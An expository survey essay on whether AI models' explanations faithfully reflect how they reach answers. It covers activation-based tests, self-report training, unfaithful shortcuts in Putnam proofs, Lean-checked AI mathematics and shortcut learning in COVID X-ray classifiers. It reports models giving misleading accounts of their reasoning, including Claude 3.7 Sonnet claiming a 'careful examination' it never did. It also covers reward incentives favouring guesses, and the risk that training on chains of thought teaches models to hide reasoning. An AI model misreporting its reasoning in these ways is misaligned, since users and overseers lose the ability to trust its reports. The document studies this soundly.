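| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| Training | Rewards for the model's own responses | Examples of choices |
| Rule | One attribute decides | Five weights for each of 100 people |
| Text examined | Reasoning before the decision | Answer to a direct question |
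| Score | Does the text cite the attribute as a reason? | Correlation with the weights used |

The most important difference is probably that Plunkett and colleagues asked their models a direct question. They point out that they measured what models can report, while studies of written reasoning usually measure what models mention without being asked. Their scoring is also less strict, because a correlation can be high even when the reports are only roughly right.

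The loan model might therefore have named nationality if someone had asked which attribute decided its recommendations. *Tell Me About Yourself* gives some reason to expect this. It fine-tuned models on risk-seeking or risk-averse economic choices, and the models could then describe this tendency, although none of the training examples had described it. But a model has probably learned a general idea of risk-taking before fine-tuning, which may only need to make that tendency permanent. It is less likely to already have an idea of approving loans for Canadians. Asking the loan model directly would be the simplest way to find out.

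Even a correct report wouldn't show that the model had examined its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model on choices may, as a side effect, have taught it to state the matching weights. GPT-4o would then have learned to choose and to report separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have learned to add and to explain addition, except that GPT-4o's reports would be roughly right.

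### Searching the activations for the explanation

Models learn few of their rules from researchers, so other studies have tried to compare models' explanations with measurements taken inside the network. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. Bergman is the link between the two steps.

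Each model answered and then explained its answer. Another language model picked out the link that the explanation named. The researchers then searched for the link in the activations from the original question, at the end of the name it started from (here *Persona*), using a method that has the model describe its own activations in words. They count an explanation as faithful if the link it names appears in at least one of these descriptions. The last three columns below cover only the questions that the model got right:

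| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the correct link | Correct link found in activations | Explanation counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

In about a third to a half of the correct answers, the search didn't find the correct link. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have taken a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. If so, an explanation that mentions Bergman gives a correct argument that the model didn't use. But the search may also have missed some links, and so counted some faithful explanations as unfaithful.

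A successful search can also mislead, because reading the title *Persona* may activate information about Bergman even if the model gets Sweden directly from the title. The paper describes its framework as a test of whether the concepts in an explanation influence the answer, but this version only tests whether they are present.

A second version does test influence. The models sorted news articles and legal documents into categories and explained their choices. The researchers subtracted each concept named in the explanation from the activations and checked whether the probability of the chosen category changed. If an explanation names three concepts and each of two changes the probability when removed, it scores two thirds. For news articles that the models sorted correctly, the average score was 54.6% for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B model, so larger models weren't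 consistently more faithful. The score doesn't measure completeness, so an explanation that names one minor influence and omits the main one can still get 100%.

### A match that says little about causes

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much matching features inside a network reveal about what drives its answer. They had five small open models answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, and kept the cases where both answers were the same. They recorded the activations at the point where the model gave its answer, broke them down into features, and compared which were active in the two runs.

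Suppose 40 features are active when the model answers directly, 50 when it answers after reasoning, and 30 in both. There are 60 different features in total, so the overlap by one of the paper's measures is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. To test whether the shared features mattered, the researchers removed them from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

Removing shared features usually had a clear effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run had almost none. But agreement between the runs was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Cases with above-median agreement had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap shows which features the runs share, but not how much those features contribute to the answer.

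They tested their own measures of overlap, not NeuroFaith, which compares activations with the words of an explanation. Their result is still a reason for caution about the figures for two-step questions, which also rely only on a match. The result doesn't affect the classification scores in the same way, because Bhan and colleagues got those by intervening.

Wang and colleagues' test has its own weakness as a measure of faithfulness, because it never checks the content of the written reasoning. Shared features could cause the answer even if the text were a false account of how the model reached it. In one example about the decline of Chinese folk art, the researchers compared the important shared features with the text and found that some were never stated in it.

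### Which words matter to the answer and the explanation

A less detailed comparison uses the input instead of the features. If the word "sails" strongly affects a model's answer, it should arguably affect its explanation too. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models.

They estimated each word's importance in two ways. LIME hides random sets of words and measures how the probability of the model's output changes. Layer integrated gradients instead use the network's own mathematics to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. The researchers ranked the words by their importance to the answer and again by their importance to the explanation, and compared the rankings with Spearman's formula:

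agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *m* is the number of words. Suppose five words rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the explanation. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the agreement is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

Across the models and sets of questions, agreement averaged 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. It hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but it could vary a good deal between explanations of the same answer. For one question about sailing, the model chose "windy". The explanation with the highest agreement (0.25) was that wind fills the sails, while the one with the lowest (0.08) focused on calm seas.

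The rankings could differ even if an explanation is accurate, because an explanation is longer than a one-word answer and may draw on more of the question. These low figures therefore don't mean that most explanations are false. Conversely, an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe how the model used them.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher agreement over ones with lower agreement. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but not from one way of measuring importance to the other. A model trained to be more faithful as measured by LIME may therefore be no more faithful as measured by integrated gradients, and the experiment can't show which measure is more accurate.

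### Training models on measurements of themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses such measurements as the correct answers in training. The researchers trained models to report three kinds of fact about another model or about themselves:

- **What a feature responds to.** If a feature is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris, the model should describe it as city names. The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, where software has labelled many features by looking at the texts that activate them.
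- **What happens when someone changes an activation.** Researchers take activations from "Rome is the capital of" and copy them into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The model has to report whether the next word changes from "France", and to what.
- **What happens when someone removes a hint.** The model sees a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: A", for example, and has to report whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers get the correct answer by running the question both ways.

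For the first two tasks, they feed the feature or activation into the model as though it were a word in the question. They then tested the trained models on new features and questions:

| Task | Model trained to explain itself | A different model trained to explain it | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Changed activations in Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
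| Removed hints for Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |

In the first row, a language model scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with Neuronpedia's labels. The other rows show the share of reports that were entirely correct. Training made a large difference in every case. Without it, Qwen said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged for this to happen in about half of them. That matches the low rates at which models mention hints in their reasoning.

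Training a model to describe its own features also takes less data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen's final scores were lower, and it reached 24% to 66% of them with the same share of examples.

The labels used as correct answers for the first task are unreliable. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and blamed the trained model without qualification for only about 28 of them. Poor labels accounted for about 44. For example, Neuronpedia labeled one feature as responding to technical terms, but it responded to phrases like "rather than". The trained model correctly described these phrases as comparisons or contrasts, so it had learned to do more than copy the labels' mistakes.

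In all three tasks, the researchers gave a copy of the model extra training and had it describe the original, which they left unchanged. They accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. If the trained copy also answered the questions, its reports might no longer match what it did.

### Does a model explain itself better than others can?

A model has what the researchers call privileged access if, after training, it explains its own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The results in the table support this. Even against a larger model, the advantage held: the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explained its own features better than the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 63.9 on them.

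However, close relatives of a model do about as well as the model itself, or better. Llama 3 8B, the previous version, scored 77.0 on the features of Llama 3.1 8B, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 57.1 on that model's features, well above the model's own 43.5. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. An unrelated model has to learn to read activations in an unfamiliar format. When the researchers first trained a translation layer to convert the small model's activations into the large Llama's format, the large Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1.

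This can't explain Qwen's lead of 25 points on the hints, where both models saw only text. But Qwen may have had an easier way to get the answer. A copy of Qwen can work out how it would answer the question without the hint, and the original would probably answer the same way. The copy would then be simulating the original rather than observing what happened inside it. Its report would be useful for finding out whether a hint changed an answer, but it would provide no evidence about the steps in between.

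The same possibility affects *Looking Inward*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. It found that a model could predict its own behaviour on simple tasks better than a second model could, even a generally stronger one, but this did not hold for more complex tasks. In the experiments with swapped explanations, a model's own explanations also helped predictors only slightly more than another model's.

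### The dispute over access

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. They say a model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, with no extra information about how it produced that answer, so they think explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

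That is too strong as a general claim about how these models work. While a transformer writes its explanation, it can still read some of what it computed when it gave the answer. It is not yet known whether models use this information when they explain themselves, or which kinds they use.

Lindsey's work on introspective awareness is the most direct evidence that models' reports about their internals are sometimes accurate. Researchers added a concept to a Claude model's activations, and the model could sometimes report that it was there. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred it from the text. But noticing an artificially added concept falls short of explaining how the model reached an ordinary answer, and the abilities were unreliable.

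Plunkett and colleagues' models reported the weights behind their decisions roughly correctly, which contradicts any claim that models can't report what drives their decisions. The models may still lack access to the process, because training could have taught them to choose and to report separately. Much of the disagreement in this dispute comes from assuming that an accurate report must be introspective.

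Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the usual tests of faithfulness. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and a trivial change such as a missing comma may alter its answer, so a changed answer doesn't always show that the edited words mattered. These are good reasons to run each test many times and compare the results with those of irrelevant edits, but they aren't evidence that explanations are unfaithful. If the tests are as poor as Herrewijnen and colleagues say, their negative results are doubtful too.

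The paper suggests treating explanations as arguments for a person to assess, without assuming they describe how the model reached its answer. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This suggestion isn't entirely consistent with the paper's claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### When training rewards a convincing report

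According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, explanations are so convincing partly because developers train models to write coherent and helpful responses. Models also tend to agree with their users, who are then more likely to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Further training could make this worse if people reward the explanations that seem right to them.

Training on measurements avoids the problem only where measurements exist. Researchers can check whether removing a hint changes an answer, but they have no comparable record for most of the reasons a user might ask about. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training on facts they can check will improve reports about things they can't. Their results with untaught preferences are encouraging, but the taught and untaught preferences both concerned how heavily a model weighed attributes in a choice. They haven't tested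 whether the benefit extends to a different kind of process. It may not, because the models that learned to explain their odd behaviour in confident detail were often wrong.

Many researchers also consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on what their chains of thought say, because this could teach them to hide their real reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training a model to describe its internal operations could make its written reasoning more faithful without that risk, but they haven't tested this either. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* warns that better self-reports could lead people to rely on them too much, and recommends always checking them with other methods when the stakes are high.

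### What would count against a claim of access

Eftekharizadeh, whose tests on small models mostly failed their controls, proposes a general standard for such claims. The experiments used questions that began with a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue increased how often the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their later explanations credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. This omission doesn't show whether the explanations drew on the cue, because a model could use the cue while composing its explanation without mentioning it.

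Under the proposed standard, researchers must compare any promising effect with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the cue. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's output by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the act of inserting activations, not from the information they carried about the expert.

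For edits to a pattern that represents the cue, the standard uses a ratio:

ratio = size of the control's effect ÷ size of the real pattern's effect

Eftekharizadeh decided in advance that the ratio of a control pattern's effect to the real pattern's effect had to be below 0.5, even at the upper end of its margin of error. A pattern fitted to scrambled labels had well over half of the real pattern's effect, so the claim failed. A random pattern with the same general shape as the activations had a much smaller effect, and the claim would have seemed to pass if that had been the only control.

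Under the standard, a failed test means only that the experiment hasn't established access, since the information could have taken a route that nobody tested. A successful test doesn't establish access by itself either. For example, when Eftekharizadeh changed which option the expert had chosen, this also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the model might have responded only to the agreement.

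No one has tested models' reports about learned weights in this way. Researchers could train an open model to make choices using random weights, find the activations that represent one of those weights, and edit them both while the model chooses and while it reports. If the model bases its reports on the same information that drives its choices, the edit should shift both in the same direction, and by much more than an equally large edit to a scrambled pattern.

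## Mathematics: correct answers, faulty arguments and checked proofs

Nobody has yet shown that a model can observe how it reached an ordinary answer. This may not matter in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. But the proof has to be complete, and models sometimes get the right answer with an incomplete argument.

Besides the paired comparison questions, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* examines problems from the Putnam competition, a hard annual contest for North American undergraduates. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, in which a model takes a step that clearly doesn't follow, presents it as established, and ends with the correct answer.

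### One failed example

One problem from the 2024 contest is to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. Its solution for *n* = 1 was 2×3 + 3×2 = 4×3, although it mixed up the values of *b* and *c* when it listed them. For *n* = 2, it tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 and noted that the total, 14, is 4 × 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* from 2 upwards.

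One failed attempt can't rule out infinitely many others, and Claude's response contains none of the argument that would. For *n* = 2, the proof takes only a few lines. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so 2*a*² leaves 0 or 2, and 4*c*² leaves 0 or 1. Since 3*b*² leaves 0, the two sides can match only if *a* and *c* are both multiples of 3. Then 3*b*² is a multiple of 9, so *b* is a multiple of 3 too. Dividing all three numbers by 3 gives a smaller solution, and the same argument applies to that one, but positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever. For *n* of 3 or more, a similar argument shows that *a*, *b* and *c* would all have to be even, so they could be halved forever, which is also impossible.

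To find such steps, the researchers first discarded problems with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no, which left 215 problems. They kept only the responses with correct answers and had a language model pick out the steps that the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. If all eight answers for a step fitted the definition of a shortcut, a person reviewed the response.

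They tested an ordinary model and a thinking model from each of three companies. These are the numbers of problems that each answered correctly:

| Company | Ordinary model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 41 (19%) | QwQ 32B Preview: 115 (53%) |
| DeepSeek | V3: 81 (38%) | R1: 172 (80%) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 69 (32%) | The same model with thinking: 114 (53%) |

In all three pairs, a smaller share of correct answers contained a shortcut for the thinking model than for the ordinary one. The gap between ordinary and thinking models was 17.1 percentage points, or 18.7 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original judge. Rates for single models are rough because they count only correct answers, and one response changes Qwen 72B's rate by over two points. The researchers treat all the rates as lower bounds.

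Shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When the models retried problems where a reviewer had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new responses contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Memorised answers could explain some cases, since a model that remembers the answer needs no valid argument. But reviewers also confirmed 14 of the 17 shortcuts that the software flagged on the 2024 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended.

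It is harder to tell whether these arguments are unfaithful as well as invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues report that the strongest models classified their own steps as clearly illogical when shown them in a new conversation, and take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. But recognising an error later doesn't show awareness of it at the time, since a student who made an honest mistake in an exam could also spot it the next day. The phrase about careful examination is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the response shows no such examination. Claude may have based its answer on something it didn't write down, such as a sense that contest problems of this kind have neat solutions.

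Generalising from small cases can be fairly reliable on contest problems, whose writers like tidy answers, but it fails elsewhere. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but gives 41 × 41 for *n* = 40.

### Rewards for the answer and rewards for the steps

Much of the training for reasoning models rewards only the final answer, which software can compare with a known solution. Claude's answer to the Putnam problem would receive the same reward as a full proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets the right answer 90% of the time when it guesses the pattern from small cases and 70% of the time when it attempts a proof. Training on final answers would favour guessing, and a test graded the same way would not reveal the fault.

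The thinking models had this kind of training and still took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary ones. Careful work probably leads to more correct answers on hard problems, so rewarding correct answers also encourages careful work to some extent. But it doesn't encourage care where a guess does just as well, so Arcuschin and colleagues expect shortcuts to persist unless training methods change.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared two ways of training models on school maths problems: outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. Both produced about as many correct answers, but getting correct steps required either process supervision or a learned grader that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, the best system reduced the share with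 faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers, then had each grader pick the best of many attempted solutions. The grader trained on steps picked a solution with a correct answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other grader. So process supervision could improve the answers too. But these percentages again count only final answers, and labeling steps by hand is expensive.

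Contests that require full proofs are a better test of models' arguments. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model they tested scored below 5%, although some did well on contests that ask only for a number. Four months later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, which it had trained with rewards from a second model that graded whole proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

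By October 2026, models were working on research problems. Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all specialists in computer-checked proof, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The shortcuts in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work are therefore a poor guide to how often current models make such errors. Models still have an incentive to take shortcuts wherever a grader looks only at answers. A grader that reads proofs reduces the problem, but a model can still learn to write wrong arguments that convince the grader.

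### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on convincing a reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean for this. They write the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already proved. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 proved theorems.

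Lean has no equivalent of Claude's claim of a careful examination. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean reports the gap. An author can also add an axiom, so reviewers check that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into code by hand. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In 2026, Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. PutnamBench, the collection from which Arcuschin and colleagues took their problems, also includes versions of its problems in formal code. Varambally's *Hilbert* reports a system that produced machine-checked proofs for 462 of 660 problems (70.0%).

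Lean itself can have bugs. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. However, only a small part of Lean has to be correct for its proof checking to be reliable, and de Moura's *Lean* (2026) notes that users can export a proof and check it with independent software. A false proof would then have to pass checks by several programs written by different people.

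A more serious problem is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 + 0 = 0. With the same mistake in the Putnam problem, setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 would solve the equation for every *n*.

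People would soon notice this mistake, because it makes the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally formalised a theorem about even prime numbers greater than 2, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them, because no such numbers exist.

How hard it is to check the statement depends on the definitions it uses, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem uses only elementary terms and was already stated in Mathlib, and Anthropic used software to confirm that its 13-million-line proof proves that same statement. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have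 checked them all carefully. Xena says the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. An error in a definition would often make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but the proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem easier.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

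The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. The withdrawals aren't good evidence about error rates, because all three came from a single mistake and readers had had only a day to look for others. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

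By Xena's count, 290 results have Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so Lean hasn't checked it. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author suspects that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the rest of the formal statements with the papers, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect them to fail such a comparison.

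### A short proof that anyone can check

Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, posted on 2 December 2026, has been inspected more closely. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, for example, its axis stays in place. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether this also holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. The question there concerns bounded operators, which can stretch distances only up to a fixed factor, and closed subspaces, which contain the limits of their own sequences.

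Claude proved in five pages that the answer is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, outlines the construction. The operator is the limit of a series of simpler ones. These are built from operators that act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and send every point to zero if applied enough times. The proof assumes that the limit has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

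Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. The files also list small differences between the two, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every definition in the formal statement to check whether it concerns Hilbert spaces, which was the most important question. The auditors found that it does, and that it is not about the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They then rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checkers accepted it. The proof had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms.

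They also tried a deliberately false version of the theorem, without the word "closed". It is false because anyone can pick a nonzero point, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and take all the finite combinations of the results. These form an invariant subspace that doesn't fill the whole space. Lean rejected the altered proof, a useful control because it shows that the proof depends on that condition in the formal statement.

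The formal version is only 3,753 lines long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of the argument for human readers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from the previous month, runs to 17.4 million lines and that six checkers accepted it. Both theorems are proved, but so far only the shorter proof has given mathematicians an explanation they can follow.

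### Trusting a theorem without trusting its author

A mathematician who accepts the counterexample relies on the checked proof, not on Claude, so it doesn't matter whether Claude found the operator by insight or by trying thousands of constructions until one worked. Similarly, anyone could accept the argument of Lehrer's superstitious lawyer without trusting the cards. Readers can therefore accept a theorem with a checked proof and a correct formal statement even if the model's stated reasoning doesn't match how it reached the result.

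The paper's closing note dates the proof to 14 November and credits an internal research model. It also acknowledges that on 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on a weaker version of the question. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate, while Claude's couples copies of the same block through small disturbances. The theorem would still be true if this history were wrong. Nobody could work out the history from the Lean code, because the code contains only the steps in the final argument.

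OpenAI published even less about how its model worked. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of its proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. They consider OpenAI's label for these summaries, "reasoning traces", spurious. For the rest, readers can't tell how many approaches failed first, or whether the model had seen the main idea somewhere. Lean can't distinguish a remembered proof from a new one, since it would accept both. According to Novaknown, the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

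A reliabilist could reply that the details of the search don't matter much. On this view, if a model has produced hundreds of proofs that passed a checker, its method must be good, whatever it is, and that is a reason to trust its next answer too. This argument has some merit, because we can estimate how often a process fails without knowing how it works. If a process succeeds in all of 300 independent trials, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, since a process that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

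But the calculation needs all the trials, and a collection of checked proofs leaves out the failures. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, Lean rejects 900, and the company publishes the other 100. Every published proof is correct, but the model was right only one time in ten, so the published proofs show how well the model and the checker perform together. Varambally's system combines the two by design, using the checker's feedback to repair failed proofs. OpenAI's results on 372 of about 4,000 problems don't show how often the model was wrong either, because on the others it may have admitted that it had no proof or written a false one. The difference matters a great deal when a model has to work without a checker.

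The manuscripts without Lean code could provide a fairer record. If mathematicians or other models formalise them, the share that survives will show how reliable the model's proofs are with no checking beyond any screening OpenAI did before publication. Even that record would mostly concern research mathematics. Goldman's problem of how broadly to describe a process applies here, because "proving theorems" and "answering hard questions" both describe what the model did, and its success is strong evidence only about the first. Training on a checker's verdicts rewards a model for making each step of a proof valid. If people grade its advice on a diagnosis or a loan by how convincing it sounds, that grading does not reward valid steps in the same way, and the model's record in Lean is only weak evidence about that advice.

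## Chest X-rays and protein structures: accurate predictions without stated reasons

A chest X-ray classifier may output only the probability that a patient has a disease, and AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, outputs the positions of a protein's atoms. Neither gives reasons that could be faithful or unfaithful, and nobody can check its output step by step as Lean checks a proof. The remaining question is whether the process that produced the output is sound.

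### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

Their first collection imitated the ones those groups had used. It combined 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 from one American hospital. About three quarters of the 408 showed COVID-19 patients, and none of the hospital's did. A program that could only tell the two sources apart would have seemed almost perfect at detecting the disease. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021). The second collection was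 meant to be less confounded, since all of its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain.

The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 above a random X-ray from a patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same collection | AUC on the other collection |
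|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and an American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in the Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On X-rays from unfamiliar sources, the first network lost about 47% of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. The Spanish collection had a milder form of the first collection's flaw, because its COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and its other images came from one hospital over a different period.

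DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap, which suggests that the network's complexity didn't cause it. Another possibility was that published COVID-19 X-rays show clearer signs of disease than those of patients diagnosed by a laboratory test. To test this, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The network trained on them still scored 0.973 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.74 on those from the other.

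### How the researchers found the shortcuts

To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look at any of these for signs of COVID-19.

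The researchers then trained other networks to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into convincing COVID-19 X-rays, and the reverse. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but they are only indirect evidence of what the classifiers used.

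The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays. In one X-ray without COVID-19, the researchers replaced the side marker with one from a COVID-19 X-ray, and the network's estimated odds of disease rose from about one in a million to about even. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random, same-sized patches had a larger effect. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for a COVID-19 X-ray only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network still called it positive. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimate but left it below 1%.

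Saliency maps for medical classifiers often fail to point to the disease. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were right and the classifiers were at fault, whereas other researchers had blamed the maps. Their suspicion was supported by a test in which hiding the tenth of the pixels that the maps ranked highest changed the output more than hiding random pixels did. A saliency map is an explanation, even though the classifier doesn't write it, so it can be faithful or unfaithful. These maps were reasonably faithful, and they showed that the classifiers reached their answers by an unsound process.

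The paper concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. The AUCs alone don't establish this, since the first network kept slightly more than half of its advantage over guessing. The conclusion also depends on the suspicion that some shortcuts still work at new hospitals. For example, networks could identify a patient's sex very accurately in both collections. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a network could use sex to score well at a new hospital without detecting the disease. The researchers didn't measure how much such shortcuts contributed, but because they may have contributed, a good score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network's method is sound.

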